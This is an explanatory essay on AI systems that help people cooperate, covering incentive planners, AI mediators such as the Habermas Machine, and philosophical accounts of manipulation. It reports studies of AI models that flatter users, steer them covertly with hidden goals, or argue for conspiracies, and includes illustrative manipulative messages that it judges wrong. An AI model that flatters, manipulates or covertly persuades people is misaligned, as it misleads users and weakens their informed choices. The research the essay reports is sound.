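A permanent incentive is expensive and leaves people dependent on whoever runs it. Whether a planner can withdraw one depends on the game. In Ruth and Omar's actual situation, the Stag Hunt, the planner could guarantee a payment of *g* to anyone who works on the proposal alone. Contributing is then worthwhile for a colleague who thinks the other will join in with probability at least (3 − *g*)/(4 − *g*).

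| Guarantee to a lone contributor | Confidence needed in the other person |
|---|---|
| 3 | None |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 0 | 75% |

The planner can start with a guarantee of 3, which removes the risk entirely, and it pays nothing as long as both turn up. As they come to expect each other's help, it can lower the guarantee one step at a time, and raise it again if either begins to doubt the other. Once both are more than 75 per cent confident, they no longer need it. The main danger is that Omar thinks Ruth came only because of the guarantee, in which case her past contributions won't reassure him that she'll come without it. Asking him before each reduction what he expects would reveal this.

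The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder. A bonus for contributing would have to exceed 2 per person, or 4 in total, but cooperating raises the pair's total by only 4, from 2 to 6. The transfer of credit described at the start doesn't use up that gain, because no credit moves when both contribute. But if the planner removes the transfer, each person can again gain 2 by holding back. Cooperation may survive if they expect to keep working together, as in the earlier example where a 60 per cent chance of another task was enough. If they don't expect that, the planner has to keep the transfer.

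People may be able to take over from a bot that helps them cooperate. In Shirado and Christakis's experiment, the single bot drifted to the edge of the network in later rounds while people kept cooperation going largely by themselves. But the bot was still present and making suggestions, so only a test after its removal could establish whether they still needed it.

### Advice about whom to work with

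Some planners only advise people on their choice of partner. Such advice could improve on the choices people make themselves. Matej Hrkalovic (2022), in *Designing Hybrid Intelligence Techniques for Facilitating Collaboration Informed by Social Science*, cites evidence that people value warmth more than competence in a partner, which can lead to poor choices when a task mostly needs skill.

People may not take an AI's advice about whom to work with. *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 397 people in the UK described their ideal partner for two tasks by dividing 100 points among trustworthiness, competence, sociability and attractiveness. One task depended on trust and the other on solving an abstract problem. Participants then saw advice written by a language model and could revise their answer.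 The advice was either a recommended division of points, a recommended division with reasons, or information about what the task required, with no recommended numbers.

Between 56 and 73 per cent of people did not rely on the AI's advice, depending on the task and the type of advice. For the problem-solving task, 27 per cent relied on a bare recommendation, 33 per cent on one with reasons and 44 per cent on information alone. For the trust task, the type of advice made no significant difference. People relied on the AI more when they thought it was intelligent but less, at least in the trust task, when they thought it was socially skilled. Giving such a system a charming manner could therefore be a mistake.

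These percentages are rough. The researchers counted people as relying on numerical advice if their final answer was very close to it, but judged those who received only information by whether they ranked the traits in the suggested order, which may be an easier test. Someone whose first answer was already close to the advice, and who sensibly kept that answer, counted as not relying on the advice. Participants also described an ideal partner instead of choosing between real candidates, whose faces and reputations might matter more than any advice.

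Still, a planner should expect many refusals, especially because both people must agree to a partnership. If each person has a 44 per cent chance of accepting a suggested partner, and the two decide independently, both will accept about 19 per cent of the time. Telling Ruth that the budget needs someone good with figures may work better than telling her to choose Omar.

### Power, secrecy and simulated people

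A planner that controls ties or money has more power than anyone in the group. McKee and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their participants could refuse every recommendation. They raise the possibility of letting people opt out altogether, and ask who should direct and pay for such systems. But the right to refuse protects people unequally. Omar can decline a new colleague, but he can't make his old colleagues keep working with him after the system has suggested that they stop. In Koster's game, players couldn't refuse the planner's division, and a few rounds without an allocation would be much more serious if the units were wages.

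Giving the planner less to control is part of the answer. The 2020 bots knew only about their own neighbourhoods and couldn't enforce anything, yet they raised cooperation about as much as the later planner that saw everything. A planner that does divide resources should leave everyone a minimum that it can't take away, limit how long any exclusion lasts and let people contest the record it relies on. A minimum weakens the incentive to contribute, but Koster's results suggest that exclusion needn't be permanent to work.

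People may also object to rules they can't see. Simple versions of all three trained planners did about as well as the originals, or better on unfamiliar networks, so an organisation can use a trained program to search for a simple rule, then publish the rule and switch the program off. Even then, staff may understand that a formula favours whoever contributed most last month and still consider it unfair to a colleague returning from leave, so they also need a chance to change it.

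The last objection is that a planner trained on simulated people may fail with real ones. So far the simulations have done better than one might expect. Koster's imitation players closely predicted the takings and inequality of new human groups, even under the final formula, which was not in their training data. McKee and colleagues used much cruder simulated players, and their planner still worked with humans. But in both cases, the people who supplied the data and those in the test came from the same online recruitment platform and played the same game for small sums. They had no history with each other and no careers at stake.

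The planner that Oin and colleagues trained did worse on unfamiliar networks even with simulated players, and an office differs from a laboratory game in many more ways. Before letting such a system move money or reassign people, the organisation could run it in the background for a few weeks, without acting on its output, and compare its predictions with what staff do. If it can't predict how Ruth and Omar behave under the present arrangement, there is little reason to trust its predictions about a new one.

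## Helping people talk: mediation, advice and group discussion

A mediator needs only people who are willing to talk, while a planner needs control over money, credit or connections. The mediator changes what people know about each other and leaves the payoffs as they are. That may be enough for Ruth and Omar, since their proposal is a Stag Hunt.

Suppose they disagree about the proposal's deadline, which matters more to Ruth, and about whose name comes first, which matters more to Omar. As with the writing and the budget, they would do better to trade than to meet halfway on both. But each may hesitate to say first which issue matters less to them, because the other could take that issue and give nothing in return. A mediator that hears from both in private can suggest the trade without revealing what either said.

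Wording can also change how severe a conflict looks, and people tend to overestimate its severity. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave an AI assistant to one person in a divisive online conversation about politics. The assistant suggested ways to word messages, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. Their partners rated the conversation as better, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express their views, though their positions on policy didn't change.

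A machine can also affect who speaks. Traeger and others (2020) had 51 groups of three people play a collaborative game with a robot. When the robot made vulnerable remarks, such as admitting a mistake, people talked more to each other and shared the conversation somewhat more evenly than when it made neutral remarks or none. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* reports a related benefit from software agents in research on Afghanistan.

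### The Habermas Machine

Later systems draft the agreement themselves. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, a "caucus mediator" that deals with each person privately and then makes a proposal to all of them. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

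A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person has five minutes to write an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, based on what that person wrote. The system uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each person, then combines the rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The counting rule prevents two nearly identical drafts from splitting their supporters and letting a less popular draft win.

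People then rank the leading drafts themselves, and each person writes a private critique of the winner. The system drafts and selects again, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Finally, people rank the new drafts and choose between the first winner and the revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, divided among several experiments.

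| Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's statement and a human mediator's | 439 in 75 groups | 56% preferred the machine's |
| The revised statement and the first one | 1,692 in 349 groups | 64 to 68% preferred the revised one |
| Agreement before and after mediation | The same 1,692 | Up by about 8 points |
| Agreement before and after rating each other's opinions, without mediation | 372 in 75 groups | No change |

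The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the 56 per cent figure is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professionals. It also covers only first drafts, because the human mediators had no round of critique. People liked longer statements, and the machine's were longer, but they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

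In the table, agreement is the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. A split of three to two counts as 20 points, and four to one as 60. One person changing sides in a group of five can move agreement by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points equals about one such change in every five discussions. In one of the three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The researchers found a similar rise in agreement among 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions.

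People who only read other people's opinions did not converge, so reading them can't explain this convergence. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in discussions where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be a good account of what the group has in common, whether a person or a machine writes it. If so, the machine's main advantage is that it writes in seconds what takes a person several minutes.

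The system doesn't check facts, which is a serious gap for Ruth and Omar. If Omar writes that a colleague who stays away still gets half the credit, the system will try to accommodate his belief in its drafts, and both colleagues may endorse a statement based on a mistake. An office system should establish the facts of the task before it looks for common wording.

Endorsing a statement is also much easier than acting on it. People in the experiments never spoke to each other directly, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that such a process may do little to build trust, empathy or reciprocity. These matter more to two people who have to write a proposal together the next day than to strangers discussing the voting age.

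### Mediating a dispute

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared language models with novice human mediators in a simulated quarrel between a buyer and a seller. In an earlier collection of such quarrels without mediators, about one in five ended in deadlock and some escalated. Participants in the new experiment divided 100 points among the issues beforehand to show how much each mattered to them. The human and AI mediators received the same instructions, could see everyone's points, and decided when to step in and what to say. The paper concludes that AI mediators can calm disputes and help people reach more valuable agreements.

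Novices are an easy standard, though, and a mediator that knows everyone's points already has much of the information it needs to find a good trade. Omar might also exaggerate how much he cares about the deadline so that the mediator asks Ruth to give up something in return for it.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) also compared its system with professional mediators, but on a more limited job. The system talks privately with each party before a negotiation, helps them prepare and writes a report for the mediator. In two controlled studies of a conflict between roommates, people gave their preparation broadly similar ratings whether they had talked to the system or to a professional. These ratings were short-term, and a person can feel well prepared and still fail to reach an agreement. Even so, preparation is a sensible place to introduce such a system, because a human mediator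 can question the parties again and discard a bad report.

### When an assistant hears one side

Omar may never agree to mediation but still ask an assistant in private whether Ruth has treated him unfairly. The assistant then has only his account, and it may be sycophantic, meaning it flatters or agrees with its users more than the facts justify.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

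Three experiments then measured how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either agreed with them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Everyone rated how far they were in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table compares people who received agreement with people who received disagreement.

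| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to these two outcomes. The effect was smallest in the experiment closest to real life, where people knew far more about the conflict than the AI did.

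Even the smaller figure of 10 per cent may partly reflect people whom the critical version of GPT-4o persuaded to apologise, not just people whom the agreeable version discouraged. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. No group went without advice, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Willingness to repair a relationship also isn't always good. For example, Omar has nothing to apologise for if his manager is angry because he refused to work an unpaid evening.

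### Whose fault the conflict seems to be

These results may arise because an assistant that agrees with Omar makes the conflict look like Ruth's fault. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 version of the paper gives this some support, since the agreeing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Without a reminder that Ruth may have had her reasons, Omar has less cause to reconsider his own part.

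A more direct test went against the explanation. In an experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who had one conversation with a flattering AI did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than people who had talked to a neutral AI.

These findings are compatible if agreement mainly affects how people judge themselves. Omar may become surer that he behaved well without thinking any worse of Ruth, and still see no reason to write to her. He may also feel that he has talked about it enough. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or neutral AI, then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the flattering AI, people felt more strongly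 that they had already talked the situation through (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand them (by 0.18). Both differences were small.

Small effects may add up over repeated conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who regularly talked to the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who talked to the neutral AI. But they spent no less time with other people.

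Flattering advice may do more harm when both sides of a quarrel receive it. Suppose Ruth and Omar each have a 50 per cent chance, independently, of making the first move towards reconciliation. The chance that neither does is 25 per cent. If flattering advice lowers each person's chance to 45 per cent, the chance that neither makes a move rises to about 30 per cent.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a form of flattery in which a model takes the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. A designer can test for this before release by describing the same quarrel to the assistant twice, once from each person's side, and checking whether it tells both people they were right.

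### Warnings and better models

Warning people about an AI's flattery seems to do little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering AI. For some, a banner warned throughout that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. People who saw the banner trusted the AI slightly less than those who didn't, but they were about as convinced that they were right and about as willing to repair the relationship. All the participants talked to a flattering AI, so the experiment doesn't replicate the original effect, but it does suggest that designers can't deal with flattery by disclosing it.

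Ordinary AI advice may do less harm than advice from a model that researchers have told to agree. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included public goods and dictator games. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet the chat brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with people who had no chat. An AI told to flatter more brought them together less, but it did not drive them apart.

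Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people discount the flattery and learn from the information that comes with it. That can work in a game whose rules the AI knows. But in Omar's quarrel, the most useful information is Ruth's side of the story, which the assistant doesn't have.

Their comparison of 102 other models found no trend towards more flattery over time, and at least one company has reported progress on personal advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophantic behaviour in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 per cent of all conversations seeking guidance. A common form of this was for Claude, the company's AI model, to agree that the other party was wrong based only on the user's account. Claude was also more likely to flatter people who argued with it.

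Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations in which people push back. In a later test, models continued real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. When the subject was relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered the user about half as often as Opus 4.6 did. Another AI model graded the responses, and other changes between the two models may explain part of the improvement.

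Designers also need to choose the right test for sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* mentions two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic in a test of agreement on facts and the least sycophantic in a test of personal validation. So a model can resist false claims about history and still tell Omar that he was right about Ruth.

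*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained to push back rather than flatter may criticise users who did nothing wrong. An assistant can help Omar without taking his side or Ruth's. It can tell him that it has heard only his account, ask what she might say about the afternoon he missed, and help him write to ask her. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar style, in which the model asks questions instead of immediately validating the user, but they haven't tested it.

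### Majorities and managers

A mediator that hears everyone can still favour some people over others. Suppose five colleagues are choosing a statement about how to share weekend work. Three prefer statement A, two prefer C, and B is a compromise. The table gives invented ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much each person agrees with each statement.

| Statement | Rating by each of the three | Rating by each of the two | Total | Lowest rating |
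|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 17 | 1 |

In a ranked election, A beats each of the others by three votes to two, although two colleagues strongly reject it. Adding up the ratings selects B, and so does a rule that looks only at the least satisfied person. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that researchers tried both rules in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, but notes that people can exploit ratings by exaggerating. If the three colleagues who prefer A claimed to rate B at only 3, B's total would fall to 19 and A would have the highest total.

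The machine's statements represented minorities better than this example might suggest, since nearly all of them fell between the opinions in the group. Tessler and colleagues analysed the texts and estimated that the minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. This round of private critique has the best evidence of the safeguards for minorities.

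People's own views still drifted towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. If people had changed sides at random, the majority would have tended to shrink, because it had more members to lose. The drift may be harmless if the majority had better arguments, but the figures can't show whether it did.

The system may also predict some people's preferences less accurately than others'. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* gives the example of people who don't write in standard English, and proposes showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. In a small team, the system could avoid much of the problem by asking people to rank a few varied drafts themselves.

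Prediction is harder to avoid in a large group, where a single statement may also become too bland to be useful. The same paper suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. This could hide a minority that is spread evenly. If two people at every table hold a view, all 100 tables might leave it out of their statements, and it would never reach the next stage although 200 residents hold it. The organisers should therefore pass on each table's objections along with its statement.

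*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because even Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement.

That reply is weaker when one person has power over another. Omar and his manager could both endorse a statement that the team values flexibility and meets its deadlines, and Omar would still be working unpaid evenings. The experiments with the Habermas Machine did not test this because no participant was another's boss. Privacy also protects people less in a pair than in a group of five. If a draft mentions an objection that the manager didn't raise, the manager knows who did. The mediator should therefore ask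 Omar which of his points it may pass on, and let him end the process without giving a reason. It should also count a clear record of their disagreements as an acceptable result, so that it has no incentive to talk him into a vague agreement.

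## Influencing people without manipulating them

A system that knows why Omar hesitates can use that knowledge to help him decide or to push him. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what else defines it. The disagreement matters to designers because some messages that an office system might well send are manipulative under one definition but not under another.

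### Hidden influence, faulty states of mind and pressure

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand their own choice. A manipulator can lie, but can also play on emotions or slant true information.

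This account explains why people feel "played" when they find out they were manipulated. It also distinguishes nudges that manipulate people from those that don't. A nutrition label doesn't manipulate people, because it is open and helps them think. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly does, because it relies on people not noticing. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

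Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are harder for the account to explain, because people usually notice them. Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who openly guilt-trips another person has tried and failed to hide the tactic, and so has only attempted manipulation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, and the teenager never tries to hide anything.

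The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and an emotion should suit the situation. On this account, a guilt trip can be manipulative even if Omar sees through it, if the guilt is undeserved or excessive, though some guilt is appropriate if he broke a promise to Ruth.

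Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards count. Suppose the system sincerely but wrongly tells Omar that Ruth is free. This is an honest mistake if manipulation means causing a belief that the influencer considers false, but it is manipulation if the belief only has to be false in fact. Omar wastes his afternoon either way, so a designer has reason to check the system's information as well as its honesty.

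Nagging is a problem for Noggle's 1996 account too, since it can wear people down without giving them a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Other philosophers therefore treat some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In one example, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient agrees without being convinced. Noggle's 2025 theory tries to cover both kinds of manipulation by defining it as influence that works by inducing mistakes. Giving in to pressure against one's better judgement would be one such mistake.

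### An account for AI systems

An AI system may learn to manipulate people even if nobody designed it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes manipulation along four dimensions that don't depend on what the designer wanted.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. For example, a system that earns a point whenever somebody contributes has this incentive, though it may never learn to act on it. A system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as part of a plan for reaching an objective. This criterion separates a systematic pattern from a lucky accident, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent.

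Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable test because the question can prompt them to say they noticed something. Harm is the hardest to define because it requires a baseline. If the baseline is what a person believed at the start, correcting Omar's mistake about the payoffs counts as harm. If the baseline is how he would have changed without the system, somebody has to decide what "without the system" means.

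Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four into one definition, but they think manipulation probably requires covertness. They argue that a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, and one who knows but doesn't assent is being coerced.

The accounts differ on whether an openly disclosed appeal to guilt is manipulative. Suppose the system tells Omar that Ruth has worked late three times on the proposal, and adds that it is mentioning this to make him feel guilty enough to help.

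| Account | Is this manipulation? |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, because he knows what the system is doing |
| Faulty states of mind | Only if the guilt is undeserved or excessive |
| Pressure | Yes, if discomfort makes him agree without convincing him |
| Carroll and colleagues | No: it is persuasion if he assents and coercion if he doesn't |

The last verdict is odd because Carroll and colleagues also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and Omar can still refuse. The account of faulty states of mind handles this case best, because its verdict depends on whether he has anything to feel guilty about. But it can't handle nagging on its own, and the account of hidden influence identifies some nudges that produce no obvious mistake.

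Designers don't have to wait for philosophers to agree on what manipulation is. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, defining manipulation is often less important than identifying what seems objectionable about an influence and then asking whether it really is objectionable.

### Five checks

The accounts suggest five questions to ask about a message before the system sends it:

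1. Is it true, and does it include everything that would change the person's decision?
2. Would it still work if the person knew its purpose and who set that purpose?
3. Can the person refuse at no cost?
4. Does it serve aims that the person would endorse?
5. Does it avoid exploiting a weakness of this particular person?

Saying only true things is not enough to avoid manipulating someone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) similarly warns that political chatbots' arguments "can still mislead by omission" even when they are built on accurate claims.

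The question about purpose comes from the account of hidden influence, but it also applies when people notice the influence and misunderstand its aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which explores an interface that warns users about manipulation during a conversation, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. For instance, Omar may know that the system is steering him to work on the proposal, but not that his manager gave it a target for unpaid evening work.

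This check can give false alarms. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against relying on it in every case. A surprise party, for example, depends on hiding the invitation's purpose from the guest, but few guests would complain of manipulation. The system should therefore reconsider a message that fails this check, but it shouldn't send a false message at all.

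Informal consequences also affect whether someone is free to refuse. If the manager sulks or remembers who said no, Omar isn't free to refuse, even though no rule punishes him. The system can find out what he would endorse by asking him in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social media company could ask people how much time they want to spend on its site next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Both the company and Omar's manager may dislike the answers.

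The check on personal weaknesses requires knowing why the system chose a message, which may not be clear from the words. Susser and colleagues mention a 2017 Australian newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A gym advertisement might look harmless to anyone who didn't know that the company showed it only when teenagers felt this way. An office system therefore needs a record of what it knew about a person when it chose each message, and a reviewer who can read it.

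### Four messages to Omar

Suppose Ruth tells the system that she will work on the proposal this afternoon if Omar does, but that there is a 40 per cent chance a client will call her away. If he contributes, he gains 4 with a probability of 60 per cent and nothing otherwise, or 2.4 on average. His own work would bring him 3. The system could send any of these messages:

- **The full report:** "Ruth plans to join you this afternoon, but there's a 40 per cent chance a client will call her away."
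- **The selective report:** "Ruth plans to join you this afternoon."
- **The invented promise:** "Ruth has promised to be there whatever happens."
- **The appeal to guilt:** "Ruth will be so disappointed if you let her down again." The system chooses this because its records show that Omar is agreeable and finds it hard to say no.

| Message | True and complete? | Works if he knows its purpose? | Free to refuse? | Serves his aims? | Avoids a personal weakness? |
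|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selective report | True but incomplete | No, he would ask what is missing | Yes | No, he loses 0.6 on average | Yes |
| Invented promise | No | No | Yes | No, he loses 0.6 on average | Yes |
| Appeal to guilt | Perhaps true, but incomplete | Probably not | Only by feeling bad | No, he loses 0.6 on average | No |

The full report passes every check. It will probably keep Omar away, which is the right result because he does better on his own work today. The system can then look for an afternoon when Ruth has no client waiting. If the chance of an interruption were only 10 per cent, contributing would bring Omar 3.6 on average, and an equally honest report would give him good reason to come.

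The selective report contains no false statements, so a program that only checks facts would approve it. But it leaves out the one detail that should change Omar's decision. A useful test for an omission is whether he would choose differently if he knew about it.

The invented promise would be wrong even if the client never called. Omar would have made his decision based on false information, and Ruth would have to answer for a promise she never made. The system could easily ask Ruth instead whether she is willing to make the promise.

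The appeal to guilt is the least clear case, because Ruth may really be disappointed. The system could instead say that she has written four pages that will earn nothing unless someone prepares the budget. Omar might feel guilty about that too, and if he had agreed to prepare the budget, that guilt would be appropriate. The original message is objectionable because the system chose it for its effect on someone who can't easily refuse. If the system does this with every task, the most agreeable member of a team will end up doing most of the work.

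Omar might still be able to think for himself after such a message. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. That is a good reason not to exaggerate what one message does to Omar, but the message is still unacceptable because the system exploited a weakness of his and he lost an afternoon as a result.

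### How strongly AI can influence people

These checks matter because AI systems can be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In nearly 19,000 text conversations, the persuaders tried to change people's views on British policies or get them to give to charity. Nobody told the people being persuaded whether their partner was human or AI.

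On a 100-point scale, AI moved people's views about 13 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, the fundraisers 6.9 and the debaters 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

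People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The designer therefore has to check whether the system's messages are true, rather than leaving that to Omar.

The charity experiment is closer to cooperation, because people gave up their own money for others. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. The effect of AI on policy views also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the conversations. One persuasive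 conversation may get someone to write a proposal, but it probably won't make cooperation a lasting habit.

AI can be as persuasive when it argues for falsehoods as when it argues for truths. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This safeguard is easy to add and would probably prevent many invented promises, but it wouldn't stop a system from mentioning only the facts that support its case.

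### Covert and open persuasion

Trying to influence people secretly worked badly in an eight-week experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their existing view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

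| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a specific proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Part of the reason is that the chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to influence never encountered the covert message. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

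People who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely than others to find it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the open conversation was also longer and more focused. An office assistant would have far more chances to mention a shared proposal than a general chatbot has to mention basic income. But more chances may not help much, because Velez and colleagues found no larger effect among people whose earlier conversations had contained more openings. The experiment does at least show that people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still change their minds, so a system doesn't need secrecy to be effective.

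Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasive effects of AI found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Offices may be an exception, because staff often have to use the system their employer chose.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is not enough to protect them from manipulation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. They all talked to a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Disclosure may therefore make people more receptive to an AI adviser, even though it can make them less cooperative with an AI partner.

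The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is not a reliable measure of its influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and the results differed between countries and topics. An employer therefore needs to examine both the model's messages and their effects, in the country and kind of work where it plans to use the system.

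### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

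While the Act was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discussed how to establish that a program uses a technique "purposefully", and proposed looking at incentives, intent and covertness. The final text kept "purposefully" but covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so a designer can't rely on having meant no harm.

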